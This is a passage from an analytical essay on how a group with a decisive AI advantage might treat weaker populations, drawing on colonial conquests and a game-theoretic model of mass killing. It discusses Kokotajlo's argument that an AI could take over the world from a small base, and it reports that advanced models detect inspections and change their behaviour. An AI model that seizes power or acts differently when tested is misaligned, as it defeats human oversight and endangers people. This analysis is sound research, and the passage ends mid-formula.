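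Aid is an imperfect measure of kindness. Governments also use it to win influence and contracts, so the total overstates what they give out of concern. But the total leaves out private charity, and some voters may oppose aid because they think it doesn't work, not because they don't care.

Even so, the figures offer some support for Drexler. If the donors' income grew a thousandfold and they still gave 0.26 percent, they would give about $174 trillion a year, which is more than the whole world now produces. That would be about $25,000 each for seven billion people. The weaker population could live comfortably even if the dominant group were no more generous than today's rich countries, provided that the cost of land and other scarce goods did not use up the money.

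The larger worry is that donors can stop giving. Recipients had no vote on the 2025 cuts, but they could still turn to other donors, and Germany overtook the United States to become the largest. A population that depended on a single dominant group would have no alternative.

### Hume on justice and weakness

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the Scottish philosopher David Hume imagines a species of rational creatures who live among humans but are too weak in body and mind to resist or to make people feel their resentment. Hume thought that people would have a duty of humanity to treat these creatures gently, but no duties of justice toward them. The creatures could have no property, because "our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions".

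This follows from Hume's view of what justice is for. People respect each other's property because everyone gains from the arrangement. I leave your harvest alone so that you will leave mine alone. If you could never touch my harvest, I would gain nothing from the rule. A decisive advantage would remove the rough equality that justice needs on this account. Hume also thought property rules would be pointless if nature supplied everything in unlimited amounts. AI might bring plenty of most things, but as long as land stayed scarce, the farmer would still need property rights, and the dominant group would have no self-interested reason to respect them.

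The Athenian envoys at Melos likewise said that questions of right arise only between equals, but they left out the duty of kindness. Hume did not think that every powerful people was entitled to act like the masters in the example. He wrote that Europeans' superiority over Native Americans had tempted them to imagine themselves in that position and to throw off justice and even humanity.

Many philosophers reject Hume's conclusion. Immanuel Kant, for example, held that people have rights because they are rational beings, whether or not they can defend themselves. Modern law is closer to Kant. A newborn baby can't retaliate against anyone, yet courts will protect its inheritance from an uncle who tries to take it. A follower of Hume could say that babies have parents to defend them and will one day grow up, but the example at least shows that a legal system can protect people who have no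 power of their own.

The law protects property because other people enforce it, and they would have to be willing to enforce it for the farmer too. Many legal systems have strictly protected citizens' property while allowing outsiders' land to be seized. The farmer would be safer if the title to the valley were held in the same registers and under the same courts as the dominant group's property, because a judge who cancelled the farmer's title would then make the group's own titles less secure. Whether people in that group would want equal treatment for outsiders depends on their values.

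If the law doesn't protect the farmer, the farmer can rely only on kindness, which may not be enough for coexistence. A kind ruler could supply food, medicine and a good income while still deciding where everyone lives and what the local council may do. People also tend to be kinder to those who please them, so a dependent population would have a reason not to complain. Its position would be most secure if kindness required little sacrifice and many independent people could provide it, and least secure if one leader controlled the aid and also wanted the land.

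### Promises that the weaker side could check

A believable promise would give the weaker population more security than kindness would. Rendall and colleagues raise the possibility that very capable AI could help countries make binding commitments. For example, a dominant group could promise never to take the farmer's valley, train the AI systems that run its army to refuse any order to do so, and invite foreign inspectors to examine those systems.

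The inspectors would have to establish that the systems would really refuse, that these systems and no others control the army, and that nobody will replace them next year. None of this is easy. The inspectors could stage a false order to seize the valley and see whether the systems refuse, but Rendall and colleagues report that the most advanced models can often detect tests and sometimes change their behaviour in response. AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, so a second army's software could go unnoticed in another data centre. And the weaker side would have to carry out the inspection with inferior AI, or trust tools the dominant group supplied.

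Even perfect inspection would not make the promise binding. A satellite can show the farmer that soldiers are on their way, but it can't stop them. For the promise to hold, the dominant group has to lose something by breaking it. The group could put wealth worth 60 under the weaker population's control, to be forfeited if it took a valley worth 50. But a group with a decisive advantage could take back the deposit along with the valley. To bind itself, it would have to permanently give up enough power that it could no longer impose its will on this matter.

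A leader would have the best reason to give its rivals a reliable guarantee before its advantage became decisive. As in the commitment problem, rivals who expect to lose everything later may attack while they still can. If the leader would lose 15 units of value in a last desperate war and 8 by giving the guarantee, it should want to give the guarantee. This reason disappears once nobody can hurt the leader. Drexler also recommends working out draft agreements early, so that governments have them ready when they realise how much AI will change.

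Drexler also suggests building weapons that can only defend, which would let a weaker country protect itself without frightening its neighbours. If such weapons worked, the weaker country would not have to rely on promises or kindness, but then the stronger country would not have a decisive advantage over it.

Rendall and colleagues point out that better commitments could also make coercion easier. A threat often fails because the target doubts that anyone will carry it out, especially if doing so would harm or shame whoever made it. A dominant group could remove that doubt by showing the farmer's government a system that automatically cuts off the country's electricity after a missed payment and that no official can overrule.

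## What happened in past encounters between unequal powers

In 1835 about 900 Māori settlers landed on the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, and destroyed a society that outnumbered them two to one. India has a modern navy and more than a billion people, yet it leaves North Sentinel's few dozen or few hundred inhabitants alone. How the stronger people behaves depends more on what it wants, and what it would take to get it, than on the size of the gap between the two.

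| Encounter | Size of the gap | What the stronger side wanted | What it did | Deaths or population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal in the Indian Ocean, 1506–15 | Better ships and naval guns; usually about 1,000 soldiers | Control of trade | Seized ports and left most inland empires alone | No reliable total |
| Mexico, 1519–21 | About 500 Spaniards at first, with steel, horses and cannon, against an empire of millions | Gold, land, labour and converts | Conquered the Aztecs with local allies, then imposed forced labour | 3 to 52 million people beforehand; 12 to 25 million deaths in three epidemics by 1578 |
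| Peru, 1532–72 | 168 Spaniards at first, against a larger empire in civil war | Gold, silver, land and labour | Ruled through captive and puppet emperors, then directly | 4 to 44 million people in Inca territory beforehand; a steep fall afterwards |
| British India, 1757–1947 | Stronger finances and navy, later modern industry | Revenue, trade and soldiers | Ruled through Indian soldiers, officials and princes | Tens of millions of famine deaths; historians dispute how far Britain was to blame |
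| Tasmania, 1803–47 | Firearms, and about 23,500 colonists by 1830, against a few thousand people with spears | Grazing land | Took the land and exiled most of the survivors | From 4,000 or more people to 47 in the exile settlement |
| Chatham Islands, 1835–63 | Muskets against people who had renounced war | Land and labour | Killed about a sixth of the Moriori and enslaved the rest | From at least 2,000 people before contact to 101 in 1862 |
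| Japan, 1853–1911 | Steam warships against old coastal guns | Ports, coal and trade | Imposed unequal treaties and later gave them up | Few deaths from foreign attacks |
| Congo Free State, 1885–1908 | Rifles, steamboats and a colonial army | Ivory and rubber | Forced people to work by taking hostages, maiming and killing | A loss of about 1 million to more than 10 million people |
| Italy and Ethiopia, 1896 | Italy had more industry; Ethiopia had the larger army and many modern rifles | A protectorate | Invaded, lost at Adwa and recognised Ethiopia's independence | Roughly 10,000 or more dead on both sides together |
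| United States and Soviet Union, 1945–49 | The only nuclear arsenal, with fewer than 200 bombs | Security, and a Western Europe free of Soviet control | Built alliances and did not attack | No nuclear attacks after August 1945 |
| North Sentinel, since 1947 | A modern state against bows and arrows | Very little | Sent visitors, then banned contact | A few dozen to a few hundred people today |

None of these powers could replace the weaker population's labour with machines, and none had good reason to think its lead would last forever. The cases are therefore better evidence about motives and obstacles than about what a group with a decisive AI advantage would do.

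### Mexico and Peru

Hernán Cortés sailed for Mexico in 1519 although the governor of Cuba had withdrawn his support. *The Conquest of the Americas (Fifteenth and Sixteenth Centuries)* describes how Cortés won over the Totonacs, the Tlaxcalans and other peoples who opposed the Aztecs, often after fighting them first. He told the emperor, Moctezuma, that he came as a royal envoy, and then took him hostage. The Spaniards suffered heavy losses in 1520 when the Aztecs drove them out of Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital. Cortés returned the next year with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local warriors, and the city fell after a siege.

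Francisco Pizarro used a similar method in Peru. He approached the Inca emperor with promises of peace, ambushed his retinue, captured him, gave orders through him for months and then killed him. The Spaniards kept ruling through puppet emperors. One of them, Manco Inca, escaped and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake the old capital, Cuzco.

The conquerors of Mexico wanted a living workforce. *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico* (Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues, 2002) describes the encomienda, a system under which settlers treated Mexicans as virtual slaves, fed them badly and overworked them on farms and in mines. Smallpox killed 5 to 8 million people in 1519 and 1520, and epidemics that began in 1545 and 1576 killed another 7 to 17 million. Acuna-Soto and colleagues argue that the later epidemics were probably haemorrhagic fevers native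 to Mexico, carried by rodents and made worse by drought and ill-treatment. If so, many people died of a local disease because of how their new rulers treated them.

Researchers disagree about why the Indigenous population of the Americas collapsed after Europeans arrived. *The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas* contrasts the most widely accepted explanation, that Indigenous people had no inherited resistance to European diseases, with one that gives as much weight to war, killing, poor sanitation and falling birth rates. The population figures are also uncertain, and estimates for Mexico alone differ by a factor of more than 17. Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019), in *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying*, combined 119 regional estimates and put the population of the Americas at about 60 million in 1492 and roughly 90 percent lower a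 century later.

*Microorganisms as Shapers of Human Civilization, from Pandemics to Even Our Genomes* puts Peru's population at about 10 million in 1532, 8.3 million around 1550 and 1 million in 1791. On those figures, most of the loss came after Spain had taken control. Spain needed workers and so had a reason to keep people alive, but Peru still suffered one of the worst population collapses in history.

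### Kokotajlo's argument from the conquistadors

In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, used these conquests to argue that an AI system could take over the world without becoming stronger than everyone else combined. Many people he respected thought otherwise. Cortés and Pizarro started with a tiny fraction of their opponents' resources, knew little about the places they invaded, and fought other Spaniards along the way. Their weapons were better than the local ones but far from invincible. The argument applies readily to a human faction with AI, which would resemble the conquistadors more closely than a machine would.

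Kokotajlo's third example is Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal from 1506. Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and some of his enemies had more cannon than he did. Kokotajlo thinks technology explains only part of these successes. He doubts 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had trained them to use all his equipment and then left. He suggests the Europeans also had more experience dealing with unfamiliar societies, so they could judge which promises they could break and which outrages people would tolerate.

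The main objection is that the conquests were mostly due to disease. Before Pizarro invaded, an epidemic killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac and his chosen heir, and their deaths set off the civil war that Pizarro exploited. In Mexico, smallpox killed Moctezuma's successor, Cuitláhuac. *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* concludes that such losses demoralised the Aztecs and allowed a quick conquest.

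Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in Albuquerque's success. He also pointed out that smallpox spread in Mexico only after Cortés had captured the emperor and fled the city, that it struck Cortés's allies too, and that the defenders of Tenochtitlan still fought hard at the end. Even if disease had cut the empires' strength by 90 percent, he argued, the Spaniards would still have been outnumbered a thousand to one instead of ten thousand to one. Critics answered that a state that loses most of its people and leaders becomes much more than ten times weaker, because too few people are left to give orders or carry them out. This answer is convincing for Peru, where the epidemic split the government before the Spaniards arrived, but less so for Mexico, where the Aztecs replaced two emperors and kept fighting.

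Local allies made up about 98 percent of Cortés's army, so it is misleading to say that 500 men conquered Mexico. From the Tlaxcalans' point of view, they used some well-armed foreigners to defeat an old enemy. Kokotajlo accepts the importance of allies in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, where he describes conquest as persuading people to obey, with each victory bringing allies for the next battle. The Spaniards later broke their treaties and took control of the whole region.

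The Tlaxcalans, who had allied with the Spaniards, kept a favoured status for a long time, and the Spaniards left many local rulers in place because they could not govern without them. These groups got better terms than their neighbours because the Spaniards needed them, but they still lost their independence. A faction that used AI advisers to win human supporters might also favour those supporters for as long as it depended on them.

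### How strong Europeans were before 1800

In *Myths of military revolution*, the political scientist J. C. Sharman argues that historians have greatly overstated Europe's early military superiority. The usual account is that constant war in Europe produced the drilled infantry, better guns and stronger states that then conquered the world, but Sharman says hardly any of this was present overseas. European states fought each other with massive armies but sent tiny expeditions to Asia, Africa and the Americas. These expeditions succeeded by finding local allies and, above all, by deferring to powerful non-Western rulers.

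Albuquerque's career partly supports Sharman. Portugal took islands and harbours, where its ships could help, and had neither the means nor the intention to conquer the large empires inland. Kokotajlo writes that Albuquerque had completed his plan by 1513, but that year he failed to take Aden, at the mouth of the Red Sea, and Portugal never closed that route to its rivals.

Sharman's case is weaker for the late eighteenth century. After 1765 the British East India Company, a trading company with its own army, collected the taxes of Bengal, one of the richest parts of India. By the 1790s it had more revenue than any other power in India, and the Royal Navy protected its supplies. Its ability to pay more soldiers for longer gave it a greater advantage than better muskets did.

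Times Higher Education's *Empires of the Weak*, a review of Sharman's book of that name, acknowledges that Europeans had a technological lead from about 1800 to 1950. Portuguese merchants who bowed to an Indian or Chinese ruler before 1800 were usually the weaker side, so their deference is not evidence that strong groups show restraint. The nineteenth century, when steamships and rapid-firing guns opened a large gap, is a better guide to how a group with a decisive advantage behaves, and it includes some of the worst cases.

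### Tasmania and the Chatham Islands

Britain founded a colony in Tasmania in 1803. According to The Conversation's *Tasmania's Black War*, for more than a decade the colony consisted of a few thousand poorly equipped people in small outposts, and conflict was infrequent. Then the colonists began to raise sheep. The National Museum of Australia's *The Black Line* reports that the colonial population grew from fewer than 3,000 to about 23,500 by 1830, and that nearly a million sheep moved onto the grasslands where Aboriginal people hunted kangaroo. Convicts supplied much of the labour, so the colony had little need of Aboriginal workers. The case fits Wolfe's logic of elimination well.

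Green Left's *Tasmania's Black War* reports that Aboriginal attacks on colonists in Tasmania rose from 20 in 1824 to 259 in 1830, and that colonial men's violence against Aboriginal women was probably the main immediate cause. In 1830 the governor sent more than 2,000 soldiers, settlers and convicts across the island in a human chain, but they captured only two people. Negotiators then persuaded most of the survivors to leave. According to the University of Tasmania's *Telling Places in Country (TPIC)*, they lived on Flinders Island in poverty and under strict control, and only 47 remained there in 1847.

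Historians still argue over how many people the colonists killed. In the University of Newcastle's *Noted works* (2014), the historian Lyndall Ryan recalls estimating that four Aboriginal people died for every colonist, while the writer Keith Windschuttle claimed that two colonists died for every Aboriginal person. According to an article on the Australian site So That We Remember, 219 colonists and 260 Aboriginal people were reported killed in eastern Tasmania from 1824 to 1831, but the true Aboriginal toll was perhaps 600. Even 600 would be only about a third of the Aboriginal population around 1818. Disease, hunger and exile killed many of the others, but the seizure of land made all three worse, so a count of violent deaths understates the harm the colonists did.

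The Moriori of the Chatham Islands had outlawed war centuries before people from two Māori tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, arrived in 1835. The Moriori fed the newcomers and nursed them back to health after a hard voyage. When the settlers began to claim the land, about 1,000 Moriori men met to decide what to do. Te Ara, New Zealand's official encyclopedia, reports that the younger men wanted to fight and expected to win, but the elders held that their law of peace was a covenant with their gods.

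The settlers killed about 300 Moriori, according to the Māori accounts that Te Tari Whakatau, the government's office for treaty settlements, relies on. Te Ara's *Chatham Islands* says more than 200. Moriori elders recorded 1,561 deaths between 1835 and 1863, so the first killings account for only about a fifth of them. Captors killed others, and many died of European diseases and despair. The New Zealand Parliament's *Moriori Claims Settlement Bill* records that descendants of the settlers still dispute parts of the official history, although the committee that examined their objections judged the account accurate.

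The settlers' technological advantage was limited to European guns they had bought or traded for, and the larger Moriori population might have stopped them if it had been willing to fight. But the Moriori had no outside protector. Britain annexed the islands in 1842 and did nothing about the slavery there until the late 1850s. In 1870 a colonial court awarded the settlers more than 97 percent of the land because they had occupied it in 1840, although nearly all of them had since gone home. A legal system can therefore make a conquest permanent instead of preventing it. The Moriori survived, and more than 1,700 people are now on their tribal register. In 2020 the government apologised and agreed to pay NZ$18 million.

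### The Congo Free State and British India

King Leopold II of Belgium ruled the Congo Free State as his private possession from 1885 to 1908. He wanted ivory and then wild rubber, which people had to collect from vines in the forest. His agents set quotas, held women hostage until the men brought in enough, and sent soldiers who shot or mutilated people in villages that fell short. A rise in the price of rubber made force more profitable, as in the model of labour coercion.

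Estimates of the population loss in Leopold's Congo run from about 1 million people to more than 10 million, because nobody had counted the population beforehand. They include deaths from sleeping sickness, smallpox and hunger, as well as a fall in births. Leopold's agents needed the Congolese population to survive, but they earned commissions on rubber and usually stayed for only a few years, so an agent could ruin a district, collect the money and leave the damage to a successor.

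Britain held India for far longer and ruled it mostly through Indians. At Plassey in 1757, about 3,000 East India Company troops, most of them Indian, defeated an army of about 50,000 after one of its commanders agreed to hold back his men. Around 1900, fewer than 200,000 British people lived among nearly 300 million Indians. The British therefore needed Indian soldiers, clerks, tax collectors and princes, and they left about two-fifths of the territory under the princes' local rule.

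British rule in India was less murderous than Leopold's, but it showed that rulers can value a population as a whole while placing little value on the lives of millions of its poorest members. Roughly 5 to 10 million people died in the famine of 1876 to 1878, while merchants kept exporting grain and the government restricted relief to save money. The Bengal famine of 1943 killed another 2 to 4 million. Drought and war contributed, and India had suffered famines before the British came. But India has had no famine on this scale since independence in 1947, which the economist Amartya Sen attributes to elections and a free press.

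### Ethiopia and Japan

Italy tried to make Ethiopia a protectorate in the 1890s. Emperor Menelik II had spent years buying rifles and artillery from European suppliers, including Italy. At Adwa, on 1 March 1896, about 100,000 Ethiopians defeated an Italian army of fewer than 20,000. About 6,000 people on the Italian side died. Italy's prime minister resigned, and Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence.

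Italy had far more soldiers than it sent, but Italian voters and politicians did not think a distant highland kingdom was worth another war. In 1935, however, Benito Mussolini's government invaded with aircraft, tanks and mustard gas, and occupied the country until British, Ethiopian and other Allied forces drove the Italians out in 1941. The victory at Adwa had delayed occupation by 40 years, but Ethiopia's imported rifles did not protect it from Italy's newer weapons.

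Japan made better use of its time by modernizing. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with four warships to demand access to its ports. The United States and several European powers then obtained treaties that limited Japan's tariffs and exempted their citizens from its courts. They wanted trade and coal for their ships, which they could get without governing some 30 million people. After a change of government in 1868, Japan hired foreign experts, sent students abroad, and built a modern army and industry. Foreigners lost their exemption from Japanese courts in 1899, and Japan regained full control of its tariffs in 1911.

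By then Japan had annexed Taiwan and Korea, so its history is no evidence that people who were once the weaker side become gentler when they are strong. Japan's rise does show that a weaker country can close a large gap in about 40 years if the stronger powers sell it machines, teach its students and fail to agree on dividing it up.

### Why the United States did not use its nuclear monopoly

From 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. A few prominent people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war to secure international control of the bomb. The US government proposed such control in the 1946 Baruch Plan but issued no ultimatum when the Soviet Union refused.

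The American monopoly on atomic bombs gave the United States only limited military power. It had 9 bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and about 50 in mid-1948. Teams needed many hours to assemble each one, and only a few dozen aircraft could carry them. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender.

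Soviet soldiers were also in central Europe. American planners expected them to overrun most of the Continent in a war, so the people of Paris and Brussels were in effect hostages. The United States had cut its armed forces from 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947. Soldiers overseas had demonstrated in early 1946 because the government was not sending them home fast enough, and few voters wanted to occupy the Soviet Union, which had 170 million people.

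Moral restraint is harder to measure. President Harry Truman stopped further atomic attacks on 10 August 1945 and told his cabinet he could not bear the thought of killing another 100,000 people. Yet he had approved the bombing of Hiroshima, and his officers planned to destroy Soviet cities if war came. American leaders seem to have been far more reluctant to start a war than to kill civilians during one.

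Military weakness alone is enough to explain why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union before 1948. It explains less about the next few years, when the American arsenal grew to hundreds of bombs and the Soviet Union had only a handful. By the logic of the commitment problem, the United States had a reason to strike before the gap closed. But the Soviet army could still take Western Europe, and many officials had expected the American nuclear monopoly to last longer. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to build a bomb. Moral reluctance probably mattered too, though we can't separate its effect from these causes.

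American policy in Japan and western Germany is better evidence of restraint towards people who could not resist. The United States and its allies occupied and disarmed both countries, and could have taken what they liked. Instead they helped rebuild both and returned most powers of government within about seven years. But the occupiers also wanted allies against the Soviet Union, so even in this case self-interest favoured the same policy as kindness.

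### North Sentinel and the choice of examples

North Sentinel belongs to India, which sent parties with coconuts as gifts from the 1960s to the 1990s and then stopped. Indian law now forbids outsiders to approach. The islanders have killed several people who did, including two fishermen in 2006 and an American missionary in 2018, and India did not retaliate.

Modern values surely help explain why the people of North Sentinel have been left alone, but the British Empire also had little use for their island, which has no natural harbour and is surrounded by coral reefs that make landing difficult. The nearby Great Andamanese faced the same empire with similar weapons, but their land had a good harbour, and Britain built a prison colony around it in 1858. There were several thousand Great Andamanese at the time. After epidemics and violence, only 19 were left in 1961.

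Few people would have heard of North Sentinel if no missionary had died there, whereas everyone has heard of Cortés. This biases any argument from famous conquests. Suppose that a share *p* of encounters between unequal peoples end in conquest, and that other encounters are only *q* times as likely to become famous. The share of conquests among famous encounters is then

p / (p + q(1 − p))

If one encounter in ten ends in conquest and *q* is one-ninth, half of the famous encounters will be conquests.

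Kokotajlo argued that he had not picked convenient examples. The Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, so there were no similar failures for him to leave out, and he had predicted a third case before finding Albuquerque. When an audience member asked about failed conquistadors, he mentioned perhaps six to twelve parties that had wandered about and starved. One of them landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom four survived. Spain also failed for more than two centuries to subdue the Mapuche of southern Chile. These failures weaken any suggestion that small forces usually win, though they are consistent with the claim that such forces sometimes do.

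Choosing famous cases can also leave out the worst outcomes, because a people whom a stronger neighbour wiped out long ago may have left no record of it. The cases are not independent either, since Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and Britain was the stronger power in India and Tasmania and had a part in what happened in the Chatham Islands. The share of encounters in the table that ended badly is therefore not a useful estimate of the odds of a bad outcome.

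### Four limits on domination

Four things kept some stronger groups from total domination, and AI might weaken each of them. One was the need for labour. Spain and Britain ruled large populations whose work they could not replace, while the sheep farmers of Tasmania had convict labour and did not need Aboriginal workers. But this need protected people from removal far better than from cruelty, as the Mexican mines and the Congo's rubber quotas show. It helped most when a group had skills or soldiers the rulers could not easily find elsewhere, as the Tlaxcalans and the Indian princes did.

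Even more often, the stronger side held back because control would have taken too much effort for what it would gain. Portugal did not try to govern inland India, the Western powers settled for treaties with Japan, and the United States had no wish to occupy Russia. In each case the stronger side could get much of what it wanted with less effort. North Sentinel is the extreme example, since almost nothing on the island would justify even a small effort. This limit can disappear when somebody finds a use for the land, as happened in Tasmania with sheep farming.

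Weapons and skills also spread from stronger powers to weaker ones. Ethiopia bought rifles, Japan bought shipyards and trained engineers, and the Mapuche learned to fight on horseback. Spies inside the American bomb project helped the Soviet Union end the nuclear monopoly sooner. Rivalry among the strong made this easier, because when one supplier refused to sell, a competitor usually would. But this spread can harm people who are weaker still. The Moriori suffered because European guns had reached their neighbours first, and Koreans lost their independence to Japan, which had learned from the West.

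Opposition within the dominant society sometimes changed policy too. The Spanish friar Bartolomé de las Casas helped persuade the crown to pass laws in 1542 that restricted the encomienda. Settlers in Peru rebelled and killed the viceroy who tried to enforce them, and the crown withdrew the most important restriction. In Britain, the journalist E. D. Morel and the diplomat Roger Casement exposed Leopold's methods, and a campaign in several countries pushed Belgium to take the Congo from him in 1908. These campaigners needed a free press, a parliament and witnesses who could travel, and they came too late for most of the victims. In 1830 the British minister for the colonies warned Tasmania's governor that the extinction of the Aboriginal people would leave a lasting stain on the government, but the settlers kept the land and the exile to Flinders Island went ahead.

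## How much the weaker population's labour is worth to the dominant group

The colonists of Tasmania had no need of Aboriginal workers and took the land, while Spain needed Mexican miners and kept them alive in poor conditions. *Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2015) models this contrast by treating mass killing as a decision rulers make after weighing what a population produces against what it costs them. The model predicts that mass killing is most likely where natural resources bring in a lot of money, labour produces little, a few large groups divide the population, and institutions limit how unequally the rulers can share the money. Both sides in the model are groups of people, so it needs less adjustment to fit a group with an AI advantage than arguments about AI systems that act for themselves do.

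### Sharing, rebellion and killing

The group in power has *P* members in a country of *N* people. In each period everyone produces output worth *b*, and resources such as oil bring in *R*. The group in power chooses how much to share and whether to kill the others, who can accept their share or rebel. A war destroys *d*. The winner takes what is left, removes the losers and has the resources to itself from then on.

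Expulsion has the same effect as killing here, since both shrink the other group. In an earlier version of the paper, Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2010) quote Thomas Jefferson's threat that any tribe the United States had to fight would be "exterminated, or driven beyond the Mississippi".

Both groups value next period's income at a fraction δ of the same income today. If δ is 0.9, an income of 1 every period, starting next period, is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9 today.

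The rulers can't bind themselves to keep a promise. They could take everything people produce in this period and then kill the other group, but they would lose its future output, which is worth

δb(N − P)/(1 − δ)

This is therefore the most they can credibly offer. If they promised more, they would gain by breaking their word.

The other group compares that offer with what it could expect from a rebellion. Its chance of winning equals its share of the population, (N − P)/N. If it wins, it gets this period's output and resources, less the damage, and afterwards the resources and its own members' output. If it loses, it gets nothing. A rebellion is therefore worth

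((N − P)/N) × [R/(1 − δ) + bN − d + δb(N − P)/(1 − δ)]

Peace is possible if the best credible offer is worth more than this. Cancelling N − P on both sides and solving for *R* gives the condition for peace:

R < (d − bN)(1 − δ) + δbP

Suppose that the country has 100 people, 60 of them in the ruling group, that a war destroys 5, and that δ is 0.9. If resources bring in 10 per period, the results are as follows:

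| Output per person (b) | Best credible offer | Value of rebelling | Highest R that allows peace | Result when R is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 360 | 222 | 44.5 | Peace |
| 0.1 | 36 | 56.4 | 4.9 | War |
| 0 | 0 | 38 | 0.5 | War |

When output per person falls from 1 to 0.1, the best offer the rulers can credibly make falls by nine-tenths, but the value of rebelling falls only by about three-quarters, because the rebels are now fighting mainly over the oil. Peace breaks down when output per person drops below about 0.22. This happens without any increase in hatred, because the rulers no longer have a reason to keep a generous promise and the other group knows it.

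Valuable labour protects people only if the rulers care enough about the future. If δ were 0.5 instead of 0.9, an output of 1 per person would make peace impossible even without oil. A rebel group could seize a large harvest at once, and the rulers would care too little about later ones. In this example, more productive labour makes peace easier only when δ is above 0.625. Leopold's agents in the Congo, who soon moved on, behaved as if δ were very low.

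Peace in this model isn't the same as coexistence. The rulers offer only enough to prevent a rebellion, so a group that has little chance of winning may get very little. The model also gives death the same payoff as living with no income, so a group that expects nothing from its rulers will rebel on almost any chance of success. Real people would usually want better odds before risking their lives.

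### Mass killings since 1945

Esteban and colleagues count about 50 mass killings since the Second World War, with 12 to 25 million civilian deaths. Governments carried out almost all of the killings. Between 1960 and 2000, 50 of 152 civil wars involved mass killings, but none of the 23 wars between states did.

The gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. If mass killings were as common in wars between states as in civil wars, the chance of finding none in 23 wars between states would be about one in 10,000. But 23 is a small number, and a true rate as high as 12 percent would produce no cases about one time in 20. The period also matters, because the Korean War, which began in 1950, involved mass killings, and Germany murdered millions of civilians in countries it invaded during the Second World War.

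Esteban and colleagues attribute the difference to who has a claim on the income. In a civil war, the two sides are fighting over how to divide one country's income, and killing opponents reduces the share their side will need afterwards. Foreigners have no such claim, so killing them doesn't increase anyone's share. On this reasoning, the office clerk in the leading country could be in more danger than the rice farmer abroad, because the clerk has a legal right to part of what the machines earn. The farmer loses this protection if the dominant group annexes the valley or wants the land itself.

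By the same reasoning, laws that require rulers to share wealth can endanger the people they are meant to help. Suppose a government has to pay every resident $1,000 a year from its oil income, and each member of a minority pays $1,500 in tax. The government gains $500 a year from each of them. If their work loses its value and the tax falls to $200, it loses $800 a year on each. It might then stop paying them, but if the law prevents that, it has a reason to reduce their number. Esteban and colleagues therefore warn that outside pressure for fairer treatment can make killing more likely unless someone also protects the minority.

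They apply this to Darfur, in western Sudan, where government-backed militias began killing and expelling civilians in 2003. Oil was becoming more important to Sudan, and peace agreements elsewhere in the country had raised the prospect of elections. Labour produced little, the state was weak, and the government had good reason to think other countries would be slow to intervene. Estimates of deaths range from 70,000 to 400,000, and about 1.8 million of the region's 6.5 million people lost their homes.

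Esteban and colleagues also tested the link between resources and mass killing statistically, first across countries and then across ethnic groups within them, and both comparisons supported it. Small groups on resource-rich land were more likely to be victims. The simple condition for peace does not predict this, because under it a larger ruling group makes peace easier by reducing the rebels' chance of winning. The finding fits the 2010 version better. In that version, each side's chance of victory also depends on how hard it fights, and when two groups are very unequal in size, only the larger one wants to kill the other after winning.

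Earlier researchers, whose work the 2010 paper reviews, found that mass killings were less common in countries that were richer or more open to trade. Most also found that autocracies were more dangerous than democracies. But autocracy was no longer a significant predictor once Esteban and colleagues allowed for past killings and some other differences between countries. The sociologist Michael Mann, whom they cite, thinks the most dangerous governments are those that have just begun to democratise, when groups compete to define "the people".

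Resources and labour are unlikely to fully explain how a dominant group treats a weaker population. The Soviet Union under Stalin and Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge both killed huge numbers of people, even though they badly needed workers and faced no armed rebellion. Both governments controlled most of their economies, as the owner of an automated economy might. Ideology and fear of imagined enemies seem to have influenced them more than the value of people's labour.

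The usual threshold for a mass killing, 50,000 deaths, also excludes some of the cases most relevant to a very unequal encounter. Data that use this threshold cover large conflicts between rivals well but miss the destruction of small, isolated peoples such as the Moriori and the Aboriginal Tasmanians, who each numbered fewer than 50,000. The data also contain no case in which machines had taken over the work. Labour was worth little in the most dangerous countries because they were poor, and their governments were often weak. A dominant group with AI would be rich and have a very capable state, and both wealth and state capacity were associated with fewer killings in the past.

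### When the weaker side cannot win

In the model, the rebels' chance of winning equals their share of the population, which is 40 percent. This is a reasonable simplification if both sides fight mostly with people, but a group with automated weapons could defeat a population a hundred times its size.

Suppose instead that the weaker group has a 1 percent chance of winning a rebellion. With output per person of 0.1 and resources of 10, a rebellion is then worth about 1.4, and the rulers can credibly offer up to 36. Peace is now possible at this level of output, as it was not when the two sides were more evenly matched, and it can last until output per person falls below about 0.003.

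If the weaker population has no chance of winning, nobody gains by rebelling, so the dominant group no longer has to kill anyone to make itself safe or share anything to keep the peace. If the weaker population's labour is worth even a little, the dominant group has a selfish reason to keep people alive and take what they produce, which is extraction. If their labour is worth nothing, the dominant group in the model has no reason either to kill them or to spare them.

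The result therefore depends on whether work or force is automated first. If people lose their jobs while they can still overthrow the government, they are in the situation described in the table's last row, where the rulers cannot make a believable offer. If the government becomes impossible to overthrow first, the rulers no longer have reason to fear the people by the time the jobs disappear. This gives people only limited safety, because it requires them to lose their means of resistance, and a government that misjudges its own security may keep acting out of fear for years.

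### The upkeep condition

Without fear of a rebellion, a selfish group would compare what people produce with what they use. Esteban and colleagues do not include the resources needed to keep people alive, so the condition below extends their model and is not a result of theirs. Let *u* be a person's yearly upkeep, *l* the yearly value to the dominant group of the land and energy that person uses, and *b* the value of the person's output to the group. Removal can pay only if

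b < u + l

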